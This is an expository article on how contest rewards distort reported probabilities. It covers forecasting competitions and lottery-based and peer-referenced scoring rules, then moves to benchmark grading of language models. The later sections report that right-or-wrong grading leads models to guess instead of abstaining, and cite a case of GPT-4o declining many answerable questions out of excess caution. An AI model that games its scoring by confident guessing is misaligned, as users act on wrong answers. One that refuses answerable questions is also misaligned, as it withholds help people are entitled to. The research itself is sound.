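Suppose each question has one answer with a probability of 0.8, and only the favourite knows which answer that is. Her rival knows nothing and always says 0.5. If the favourite gives the likelier answer a probability of q, she wins as long as the share of questions with a surprising outcome is below

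(1.5 − q)/2

She wins with an honest report of 0.8 if fewer than 35% of the outcomes are surprises. With a report of 0.65, halfway between her belief and the rival's, she wins if fewer than 42.5% are. Hedging worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225 per question, but each surprise hurts her score less, and winning by a smaller margin does her no harm.

| Number of questions | Chance of winning with honest reports of 0.8 | Chance of winning with hedged reports of 0.65 |
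|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.9% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 99.99% |

Monroe and colleagues show that the hedged report also beats honesty against several uninformed rivals who are only approximately honest, provided the favourite knows enough more than they do and there are enough questions. Under those conditions, there is no equilibrium in which everyone reports roughly what they believe. In the same setting but with one question and one rival, the favourite reports certainty and the rival guesses 0 or 1 at random. So the number of questions can change the direction of the distortion without eliminating it.

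The table also shows that in a long contest of 50 questions, hedging raises the favourite's chance of winning by only about half a percentage point, so a real forecaster might not bother. The distortion matters most to an organiser who wants to use the probabilities. An organiser who only wants to identify the best forecaster may lose very little, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best forecaster still wins with high probability if there are enough questions.

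They also prove that two forecasters will report almost honestly if each is uncertain enough about the other's reports and about the outcomes, and neither is a strong favourite (roughly, both have between a 20% and an 80% chance of winning). A forecaster's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as their total score improves. The curve is almost straight near the middle, and one question out of many changes the total only slightly, so the prize works almost like a payment proportional to the score, which rewards honesty most. The curve bends when a forecaster is far ahead or far behind, and hedging or exaggerating then improves their chance of winning.

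Under these conditions, the largest distortion on any question shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions. But a long contest also separates forecasters of different skill, until one is a clear favourite and the conditions no longer hold. The proof covers only two forecasters. With many good ones, each has to beat the best score among the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled entrants to exaggerate their forecasts.

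### What entrants have done

MacKay describes hedging in a small contest at the University of York in 2010, where mathematicians submitted probabilities for World Cup football matches. MacKay was leading with a few games to go, switched to more cautious probabilities than his own calculations gave, and won. Without knowing it, he had chosen almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

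MacKay concludes that entrants should have to submit all their forecasts in advance. This would stop them from reacting to the standings, but not from exaggerating or hedging. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster gains from reporting 0.95 even without seeing any standings.

The clearest case of a forecaster deliberately optimising for a prize is Andrew Landgraf's 2017 win in Kaggle's annual contest to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf, a statistician, beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. In his account, which Witkowski and colleagues quote, he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which carried prizes.

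The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces more of the interview. Landgraf simulated the games and the rival submissions 10,000 times. He estimated that his honest probabilities had a 15% chance of reaching the top five, and his optimised submission a 25% chance. The second figure assumed two entries, which the rules permitted, so part of the gain came from the second entry. His model of the rivals used data from 2015 and underestimated how many would do well in 2017, but it predicted the fifth-place score accurately.

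Other entrants gambled less systematically. Arfa (2015), whose team finished 79th of 341 in the 2015 contest, advised future entrants to "gamble more" by manually changing their predictions for a few games. He added that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this. Gambling spreads scores in both directions, so gamblers should appear at both ends of the ranking. Anyone who looked only at the winners would wrongly conclude that gambling improves forecasts.

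The field has since grown, and the 2026 contest had 3,485 entries (LaRock, 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*). For a given number of games, a larger field makes an honest forecaster more likely to lose to someone who got lucky.

These cases show that some successful entrants respond to the incentive, but not how many do. Entrants seldom publish their actual beliefs alongside their forecasts, so an organiser usually cannot tell whether a forecast was deliberately exaggerated or just overconfident.

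### Prize rules on forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen examined the 2021 rules of several public forecasting platforms. Metaculus, for example, ran tournaments that paid the top few forecasters. Good Judgment Open paid no comparable prizes, but its top 2% could earn the title of Superforecaster, which brings prestige and career opportunities. A forecaster just below the cutoff therefore has a reason to exaggerate their forecasts even without prize money. A platform could weaken this incentive by hiding the winners' names, but it might then have to offer more money to keep people interested.

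Good Judgment Open also had a flaw that affected forecasters who cared only about their score. It averaged the Brier score over the time a question was open, and many questions closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark and otherwise cannot happen, but the question then stays open for the rest of the year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it does not, that forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. For an early forecast of q, followed by a forecast of 0, the expected score is

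0.1·(1 − q)² + 0.9·(2/52)·q²

The best forecast to report is q = 74%, although the true probability is 10%. Weighting each forecast by the question's full planned duration would make the rule proper again. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the original government-funded tournament, where other participants voted against correcting it. The company used a proper rule on its in-house platform.

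Scoring forecasters by their averages also encouraged them to avoid hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 would expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 0.2 and 0.8, even if she knew that probability exactly.

Competition for rank also discouraged forecasters from sharing information. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, attracted so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One of the platform's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money. Contest prizes can therefore make the crowd less informed even if everyone reports honestly.

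Organisers can spread the prize money over many entrants instead of paying only the top few, but the incentive to gamble remains if payment rises faster than the score. Suppose each entrant's payment is proportional to the square of their score, with nothing for a negative score. An entrant can distort her forecasts so that her score is equally likely to rise by 8 points or fall by 12, which lowers it by 2 points on average. If her honest score would be 10, the gamble leaves her with 18 or −2 and raises her average payment from 100 to 162. If her honest score would be 100, it lowers her average payment from 10,000 to 9,704. The gamble raises the average payment for any positive honest score below 26, so this rule mostly distorts the forecasts of entrants with low or middling scores.

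### When exaggeration improves the average

An organiser may care more about the average of the forecasts than about individual ones. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2011) argue that competition can make this average more accurate. In their model, many forecasters estimate a number, such as next year's sales, and the closest estimate wins. Each forecaster has some private information and some that everyone shares.

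An honest estimate gives a forecaster the best chance of being close to the outcome, but it is also likely to be close to everyone else's estimate because forecasters share some of their information. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the estimates cluster and the outcome usually falls far outside the cluster. A forecaster who moves just beyond the others on one side then wins almost half the time, however many rivals there are. In the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, forecasters stand out by giving their private information more weight than it deserves.

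Suppose the shared information is equivalent to two past observations of the quantity, and each forecaster has also seen one private observation. An honest forecaster weights all three equally, so the average of a large honest crowd puts two-thirds of its weight on the two shared observations, whose errors do not cancel out. In the competitive equilibrium, each forecaster reports only their private observation. These private observations are independent, so their errors cancel out in a large crowd.

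| Average squared error (variance of one observation = 1) | Honest | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a large crowd | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| One forecaster | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Competition makes the crowd's average forecast about 18% more accurate, but it increases each forecaster's own error by half. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore warn firms that run such contests not to punish individuals later for poor forecasts. A firm that relies only on the winner's forecast should not expect the crowd average's gain in accuracy.

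The comparison also assumes the organiser takes a simple average. Witkowski and colleagues reply that, in practice, better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging, and that they can take advantage of honest reports. In the example, an organiser who knows the shared observations and their weight can subtract them from the honest average. The result is the average of the private observations, which has the same error of 1.00, and the individual forecasts remain accurate.

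The 2013 version of *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* also covers estimates of an uncertain quantity, not probabilities. Exaggerating probabilities can make a crowd's average worse. If every member correctly believes that an event has a probability of 0.8 but reports 1 in order to win, the average is also 1, and its expected Brier score is 0.20 instead of 0.16.

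## Contest rules that make honest forecasts pay

In a contest where the best score wins, the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who gets the prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with this property can guarantee that an honest forecast is strictly better for the entrant than every dishonest one.

Suppose a contest has one question, and a forecaster knows what her rivals will report. Any report she makes has one of four results: she wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it does not, or never wins. She can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so at least two must give the same result. If she believes one of those two, she can report the other without changing her chance of winning. The same argument applies to five questions, which have 32 possible outcomes and about four billion sets of outcomes in which she could win, because that number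 is still finite.

The theorem only rules out a strict incentive for honesty. A contest that always gives the prize to the same person gives entrants no reason to lie or to be honest. The theorem also assumes that forecasters know exactly what their rivals will say, which few real entrants do. An organiser can therefore try to encourage honesty by letting chance help choose the winner, or by relying on entrants' uncertainty about each other.

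### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues chose a lottery based on a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). The rule pays each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. These payments always add up to zero, so *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* calls the rule self-financing. A forecaster's report affects her own score but not the average she is compared with, so if the score is proper, reporting honestly still maximises her expected payment.

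The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF) turns these payments into chances of winning a single prize. Let the score be 1 minus the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. With n entrants, each one's chance is

(1/n)·(1 + own score − average score of the others)

The chances add up to 1, and none is below 0 or above 2/n. Take the two forecasters from the previous section, who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9. If the second reports honestly, the first has these chances:

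| First forecaster's report | If the event happens | If it does not | Overall, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

The same exaggeration that raised her chance of winning from 20% to 80% under best-score-wins slightly lowers it under ELF, even if she thinks her rival knows more than she does.

The incentive is weak, however. Misreporting a belief lowers a forecaster's chance of winning by the square of the difference between her report and her belief, divided by n, the number of forecasters. A difference of 0.15 lowers her chance by 1.1 percentage points against one rival, but by only 0.02 points in a field of 100. The reward for research shrinks in the same way. Learning that a probability is 0.8 rather than 0.5 improves her expected score by 0.09, which raises her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage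 point in a field of 100.

A simpler lottery would give each entrant a chance of winning equal to her share of the total score. Witkowski and colleagues show why this fails to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and her only rival always reports 1. If the event does not happen, the rival scores 0 and she wins with any score above 0, so the size of her score matters only if the event happens. In that case, honestly reporting 0.5 gives her a 43% chance of winning, while reporting 0.8 gives her 49%. Exaggerating therefore raises her overall chance from 71% to 74%. Under ELF, the same exaggeration would lower it from 62.5% to 58%.

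Other designs fail for a related reason. In one that Witkowski and colleagues examine, some entrants' reports determine how much other entrants' scores count. If those reports are informative, they tend to be higher when the event happens, so a forecaster's score counts for more in that case. In their example with four forecasters, someone who believes the event has a 0.8 probability does best by reporting 0.843.

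### The price of the lottery

Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and one forecaster honestly reports 0.8 while the other honestly reports 0.5. The better forecaster wins 80% of the time under best-score-wins, but 54.5% of the time under ELF. For one question and two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest with a strict incentive for honesty can do better than ELF. They also show that no such contest can reliably favour the entrant with the better logarithmic score, a proper score with no limit on its penalties.

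With several questions, the organiser can draw one at random and run the lottery on it. Honest forecasts still give each entrant the best chance of winning, even if the outcomes of the questions are related. But with n entrants, no one's chance can exceed 2/n, however many questions there are. In a field of 100, someone who is always right while everyone else is always wrong still wins only 2% of the time.

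Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a repeated version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for every question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the entrant with the most points gets the prize. In the example above, the better forecaster has a 54.5% chance of winning each point. If the same probabilities apply to every question, she wins the prize about 74% of the time after 50 questions and 98% after 500. If the prize went to the best score instead and everyone reported honestly, as in the previous section, she would win it 99.4% of the time after only 50 questions.

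I-ELF gives a strict incentive for honesty only if forecasters treat the questions as independent, so that they can learn nothing about one question from information about the others, including rivals' reports. Each question then offers a separate chance to win a point, and improving the chance of winning any point improves the chance of winning the prize.

When questions are related, an honest forecast may no longer give a forecaster the best chance of winning. Suppose she has backed one party in a group of similar states, so she expects to be far ahead on points if it wins another such state and level with her rivals if it loses. A point from that state will probably matter only if the party loses, so she does best to understate the party's chances there.

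### How many questions a large contest needs

I-ELF also needs many questions to identify the best forecaster when there are many entrants. In a field of 100, a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless rivals has a 2% chance of winning each point, so she expects two points from 100 questions. Each rival expects about one, but the luckiest of the 99 will probably win four or more.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove that with n forecasters, the number of questions I-ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n. Witkowski and colleagues had guaranteed success only with a number that grows like n² log n. No symmetric and strictly honest contest that awards one point per question, as I-ELF does, can do much better than n log n.

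If forecasters reported honestly without any incentive, best-score-wins would need a number of questions that grows only like log n. Frongillo and colleagues achieve the same rate with multiplicative weights, a method that learning algorithms use to choose among several sources of advice. If Sᵢ is entrant i's total score over all questions, her chance of the prize is

exp(η·Sᵢ) / (the sum of exp(η·Sⱼ) over all entrants j)

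The organiser sets η, a positive number that determines how strongly the lottery favours high scores. If η is close to zero, everyone has almost the same chance of winning. If it is very large, the highest score nearly always wins, and the incentive to gamble returns.

The exponential function is convex, so this lottery rewards some exaggeration. But one question can change a total by at most 1, and the exponential is almost a straight line over that range if η is small. An entrant's chance of winning therefore rises almost in proportion to her score on each question, which makes honesty nearly optimal. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if η is below 1/4 and the questions are independent, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief is worse than some closer report, whatever the rivals do.

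The actual distortion can be much smaller than the theorem's bound. Suppose η is 0.1 and a forecaster in a large field believes an event has a probability of 0.8. If her rivals' combined weight in the lottery does not depend on the outcome, her best report is about 0.81, while the theorem guarantees only that it lies between 0.4 and 1.

The table shows how many questions are enough, in contests of three sizes, to guarantee with 95% probability that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. The numbers come from Frongillo and colleagues' formulas. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

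| Entrants | Best-score-wins, if everyone were honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

These numbers of questions are sufficient, but fewer may be enough in practice. Multiplicative weights has the better guarantee only in contests with more forecasters, and even there it needs about a hundred times as many questions as a best-score-wins contest with honest forecasters. For comparison, Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest.

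A gap of 0.1 is also large. If the best entrant is perfect, someone who misses the true probability by 0.3 on every question still counts as a good winner. Reducing the allowed gap to 0.01, equivalent to missing by 0.1 on every question, multiplies every number in the table by 100.

In a contest of realistic length, the organiser has to choose between a stronger guarantee of honest reports and a better chance that the more accurate forecaster wins. With η at 0.0025, as in the table's guarantee, a forecaster whose average Brier score over 2,278 questions is 0.02 better than a rival's is only 12% more likely than that rival to win. Raising η to 0.025 makes her about three times as likely as the rival to win, but the theorem then guarantees only that reports are within 0.1 of beliefs.

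Frongillo and colleagues point out another reason to keep η small. When a contest is only approximately honest, entrants may spend time modelling their rivals instead of improving their forecasts. A smaller η reduces the benefit of doing this but requires more questions. They left open whether any exactly honest contest can work with a number of questions that grows like log n.

### When outcomes move together

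The guarantees in the table assume independent questions. If every event in a contest has the same outcome, a thousand questions carry no more information than one, and no rule can reliably find the best forecaster.

Less extreme links between events can also mislead an organiser. Suppose that either every event has a probability of 1/4 or every event has a probability of 3/4, that the two cases are equally likely, and that nobody can know which is true. A perfect forecaster says 1/2 every time. If one rival always says 1/4 and another always says 3/4, one of them will almost certainly score better than she does in a long contest.

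*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extends multiplicative weights to contests with limited dependence between questions. Each event may depend strongly on a block of up to b events, counting itself, but the outcomes of all events outside the block may together shift its probability only slightly. The number of questions needed then grows like b² log n, so blocks of ten require roughly a hundred times as many questions as blocks of one.

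The paper illustrates this with elections for local representatives. Districts in the same state form a block because a ballot measure there may affect turnout in all of them. Districts in different states are more weakly linked, through a national swing. But to guarantee a winner within 0.1 of the best forecaster, the theorem requires that outcomes elsewhere shift a district's probability by no more than half a percentage point. In a close national election, the shift would easily exceed that limit, so the guarantee would not cover one of the most popular subjects for forecasting contests.

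### Scoring against the best forecasters

As far as Srinivasan and colleagues knew in 2025, no organiser had used either I-ELF or multiplicative weights in a meaningful competition. They think one important reason is that both rules choose the winner partly at random. The entrant with the best forecasts may lose to a weaker forecaster because of a random draw unrelated to the events.

Their alternative, WOMAC (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd), involves no lottery and aims to remove the luck in ordinary scoring. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05 and happens. A forecaster who said 0.06 gets a Brier score of 0.88, almost the worst possible. If the organiser could estimate the true probability at 0.04 and score her against that estimate, her score would be 0.0004.

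WOMAC makes this estimate from the other entrants' forecasts, after the outcomes are known. For each forecaster and each question, the organiser:

1. sets aside that forecaster's reports and that question;
2. finds the weighting of the remaining forecasters that best fits the outcomes of the other questions;
3. applies these weights to their forecasts on the question set aside, which gives a reference probability;
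4. scores the forecaster by the squared distance between her report and this reference.

The forecaster with the lowest total wins. The weights are hard to fit when a contest has more entrants than questions, as most do, so Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a simpler version. It uses the unweighted average of the forecaster's most accurate peers, usually about the top 5%, as the reference.

The WOMAC paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium in an ideal contest that scores everyone against the true probability. The proof assumes that the questions are independent, that forecasters make independent errors, and that their beliefs about the truth are symmetric and most concentrated around their own estimates. The paper does not prove that WOMAC itself makes honesty optimal. It also shows that, with honest reports and similar assumptions, scoring against a less noisy reference gives the best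 forecaster a better chance of winning.

Even the ideal contest offers weaker protection than ELF because it relies on entrants not knowing each other's reports. Suppose the forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.8 knows that her only rival will report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins whenever the true probability is below 0.85, but reporting 0.899 raises that threshold to about 0.9.

In the real mechanism, the reference comes from other entrants, so a forecaster might try to predict their forecasts instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is unlikely to cause trouble, because the organiser selects the peers by their accuracy on actual outcomes, so a forecaster should expect the reference to be close to the truth. This argument is weaker when the best forecasters share a mistake. If they all say 0.1 and one entrant has good reason to believe 0.3, she receives a penalty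 of 0.04 for reporting honestly and none for copying them. Ordinary scoring would, on average, reward her for being right.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on forecasts from two past contests. One was the 2023 contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 1,683 people answered all 50 questions. The other was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by a research agency of the US intelligence community, from which they used 58 questions and 304 people. They repeatedly scored everyone on a random selection of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted ordinary Brier scores on ten other questions.

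In both contests, WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than Brier scores from the same questions, though the advantage was smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the Astral Codex Ten data, the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, as expected, since luck matters less in a long contest. Those results hardly changed when the researchers varied the share of peers in the average or reduced the field to 100 people.

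This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently, especially in short contests. But the entrants made their forecasts under other rules, so the data cannot show whether people would report more honestly under WOMAC. An organiser would also have to explain to entrants why they can lose points for disagreeing with the top 5% even when they predict an event correctly.

### Paying everyone

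An organiser who doesn't need a single winner can skip the lottery and pay each forecaster the prize multiplied by her ELF chance of winning. Suppose three forecasters compete for $3,000 and give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. If the event happens, they receive $1,090, $1,135 and $775. Each forecaster's expected payment is the same as in the lottery, so someone who cares only about expected payment has the same incentive to be honest.

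A forecaster who dislikes uncertain income may shade her report toward 0.5 when the organiser pays by score. If she believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and reports that, she scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a report of 0.5 scores 0.75 either way. She has no reason to shade her report if her score instead sets her chance of winning a lottery for one prize.

Witkowski and colleagues say organisers prefer one large prize because it attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. Netflix attracted such attention when it offered $1,000,000 for a better way to predict users' film ratings. Paying everyone by the ELF formula also leaves little money to reward skill. If 100 people share $1,000, each receives about $10 and nobody can receive more than $20.

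Metaculus has looked for a compromise. Its Peer score, much like Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. To give top forecasters more of the money, Metaculus considers in *New Tournament Scoring* dividing a prize pool according to the square or the exponential of each person's total score. It notes that with enough questions the exponential would give the whole pool to one person.

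Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 pool. The best forecaster earns 40 points per question. An equally good forecaster joins halfway through, a third earns 10 points per question, and the other two have negative scores. Splitting the pool in proportion to total scores would give the three with positive totals $571, $286 and $143. Splitting it in proportion to the squares of those totals would give them $762, $190 and $48.

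Squaring rewards skill more strongly but brings back some of the incentive to gamble. Even proportional shares leave some incentive to misreport, because bad results can't take a share below zero and because each share is divided by a total that depends on the outcomes. The second flaw is also in the simpler lottery that Witkowski and colleagues rejected. When there are many contestants, one question barely changes the total, so the floor at zero is the more serious problem.

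## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Most tests of language models also have a minimum score of zero per question. They usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining, for example by replying "I don't know". Answering therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever the answer has any chance of being correct. A random guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 points on average, and a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365.

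A wrong answer usually harms the person who asked the question. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to her, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −3 because she acts on it. An answer with a 40% chance of being right is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 to her on average. The test scores a wrong answer as 0 instead of −3, much as limited liability caps the losses of a firm's owners, so the same answer earns the model 0.4 points on average. The guess is an excessive risk because it raises the model's expected score while leaving her worse off on average.

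### What accuracy hides

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently make plausible but false statements. They imagine a Model A that always signals its uncertainty correctly and a Model B that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets all of A's points plus those from lucky guesses, so it ranks higher on any test that gives nothing for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that the field's main evaluations overwhelmingly penalise uncertainty in this way. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests would change little, and that the popular existing tests have to be scored differently. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

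Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, checked four benchmarks that have dominated leaderboards: the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag, the programming test HumanEval, and the school mathematics test GSM8K. None gives any credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the preprint, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from the published rates.

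| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions if each error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The newer model abstained on 52 of every 100 questions, and guessing three of those correctly would have put it ahead on accuracy. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that grading caused the difference in their error rates.

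### The penalty that makes abstaining pay

Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points, a correct one still earns 1 and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). This cutoff is the abstention threshold, and researchers also call it Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. A tester who wants answers only when the chance of being right exceeds t can therefore set the penalty at

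λ = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.75, a guess with a 40% chance of being right scores −1.4 on average, while abstaining scores 0. With this penalty, the model's incentive matches the interests of a user who loses 3 from a wrong answer.

A tester who dislikes negative scores can pay t for abstaining instead, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the same rule on another scale. If U is a score under the penalty, the new score is

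R = t + (1 − t)·U

R is 1 for a correct answer (U = 1), t for abstaining (U = 0), and 0 for a wrong answer (U = −t/(1 − t)). At t = 0.75, the 40% guess earns 0.4 on average and abstaining earns 0.75. The guess falls short by 0.35, a quarter of the 1.4 shortfall under U. Group-relative training works identically with U and R, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

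Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in the prompt, an approach called open-rubric evaluation. Otherwise, the prompt doesn't specify whether a model that is 60% confident should answer or abstain. Testers can also ask the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

### Whether models obey a stated rule

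The *Nature* version includes a case study of four frontier models. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. On the second scale, the gap between a model's score and that of constant abstention is

(share of questions answered) × (accuracy on those questions − t)

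The four models responded to the rule, but not nearly enough. At a threshold of 0.75, each was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered.

Other tests found that models barely respond to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and announced penalties from 1 to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found no significant change in abstention for penalties from 0.1 to 100, although the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99% over that range. At high penalties, the models would have lost far fewer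 points if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence was below that level.

Moon tested whether a rise in abstention is caused by the threshold or just by the mention of abstaining. The main experiment used 500 short factual questions and twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In half of the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

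| Average abstention | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when errors carried a larger penalty.

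The limited room for abstention to rise from 93% does not explain the result, because four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. The small models' choices were also inconsistent. Without the line, on an average of 13.5% of questions, they declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one, which no fixed belief could justify.

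A model might ignore the threshold because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether they would give that answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions, even these two abstained only about 3 points more often at the highest threshold than at the lowest.

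The small models had some usable information about their own accuracy. Moon asked them whether their answers were true, converted the replies into probabilities using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%. The conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a harder set at t = 0.75, the method scored worse than always abstaining.

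Moon's evidence comes from small models, and the four frontier models in the *Nature* paper at least moved in the right direction. Some models are also too cautious. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its chance of being right was above 10%. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

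### Training on the penalty

Developers can also put the penalty into the training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards in group-relative training. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, but the first gave −1 for abstaining and the second gave 0.

Under the first reward, abstention soon fell almost to zero. If a group of sampled answers contains a correct one, every abstention scores below the group's average, so training makes abstaining less likely. If the group contains only errors and abstentions, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it, so neither kind of group makes abstaining more likely. Errors also score below average when the group contains a correct answer, but a model has to attempt an answer to be right, so training that encourages correct answers encourages attempts in general.

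Under the second reward, abstaining scores above the group average when no answer in the group is correct. Wei and colleagues tested this reward on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 44% correct and 19% wrong after this training, compared with 52% correct and 48% wrong after right-or-wrong training. The penalty therefore reduced correct answers by 8 and wrong answers by 29 per 100 questions. Accuracy was still higher than the 38% measured before training.

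In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model without retrieved documents and got a less favourable trade-off. Their own method, also called KARL, rewards abstaining only if none of the sampled answers to a question is correct. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 if an error costs 1 | Points per 100 if an error costs 3 |
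|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right or wrong (1, 0) | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

Right-or-wrong training did not increase errors here. It eliminated abstention but also taught the model to find more correct answers. It is the best of the four if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. KARL is best for penalties from there up to 1.5, and training with a fixed penalty is best for larger ones.

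Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. Raising it to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only 63%. The first increase would suit almost any user, but the second makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

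A developer would rather have one model that adapts to whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by varying the penalty and stating it each time, but its abstention rose by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected this, so that the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, but the learned caution was fragile. When asked to reply in a few words, the model answered 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75.

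### Collapse into always abstaining

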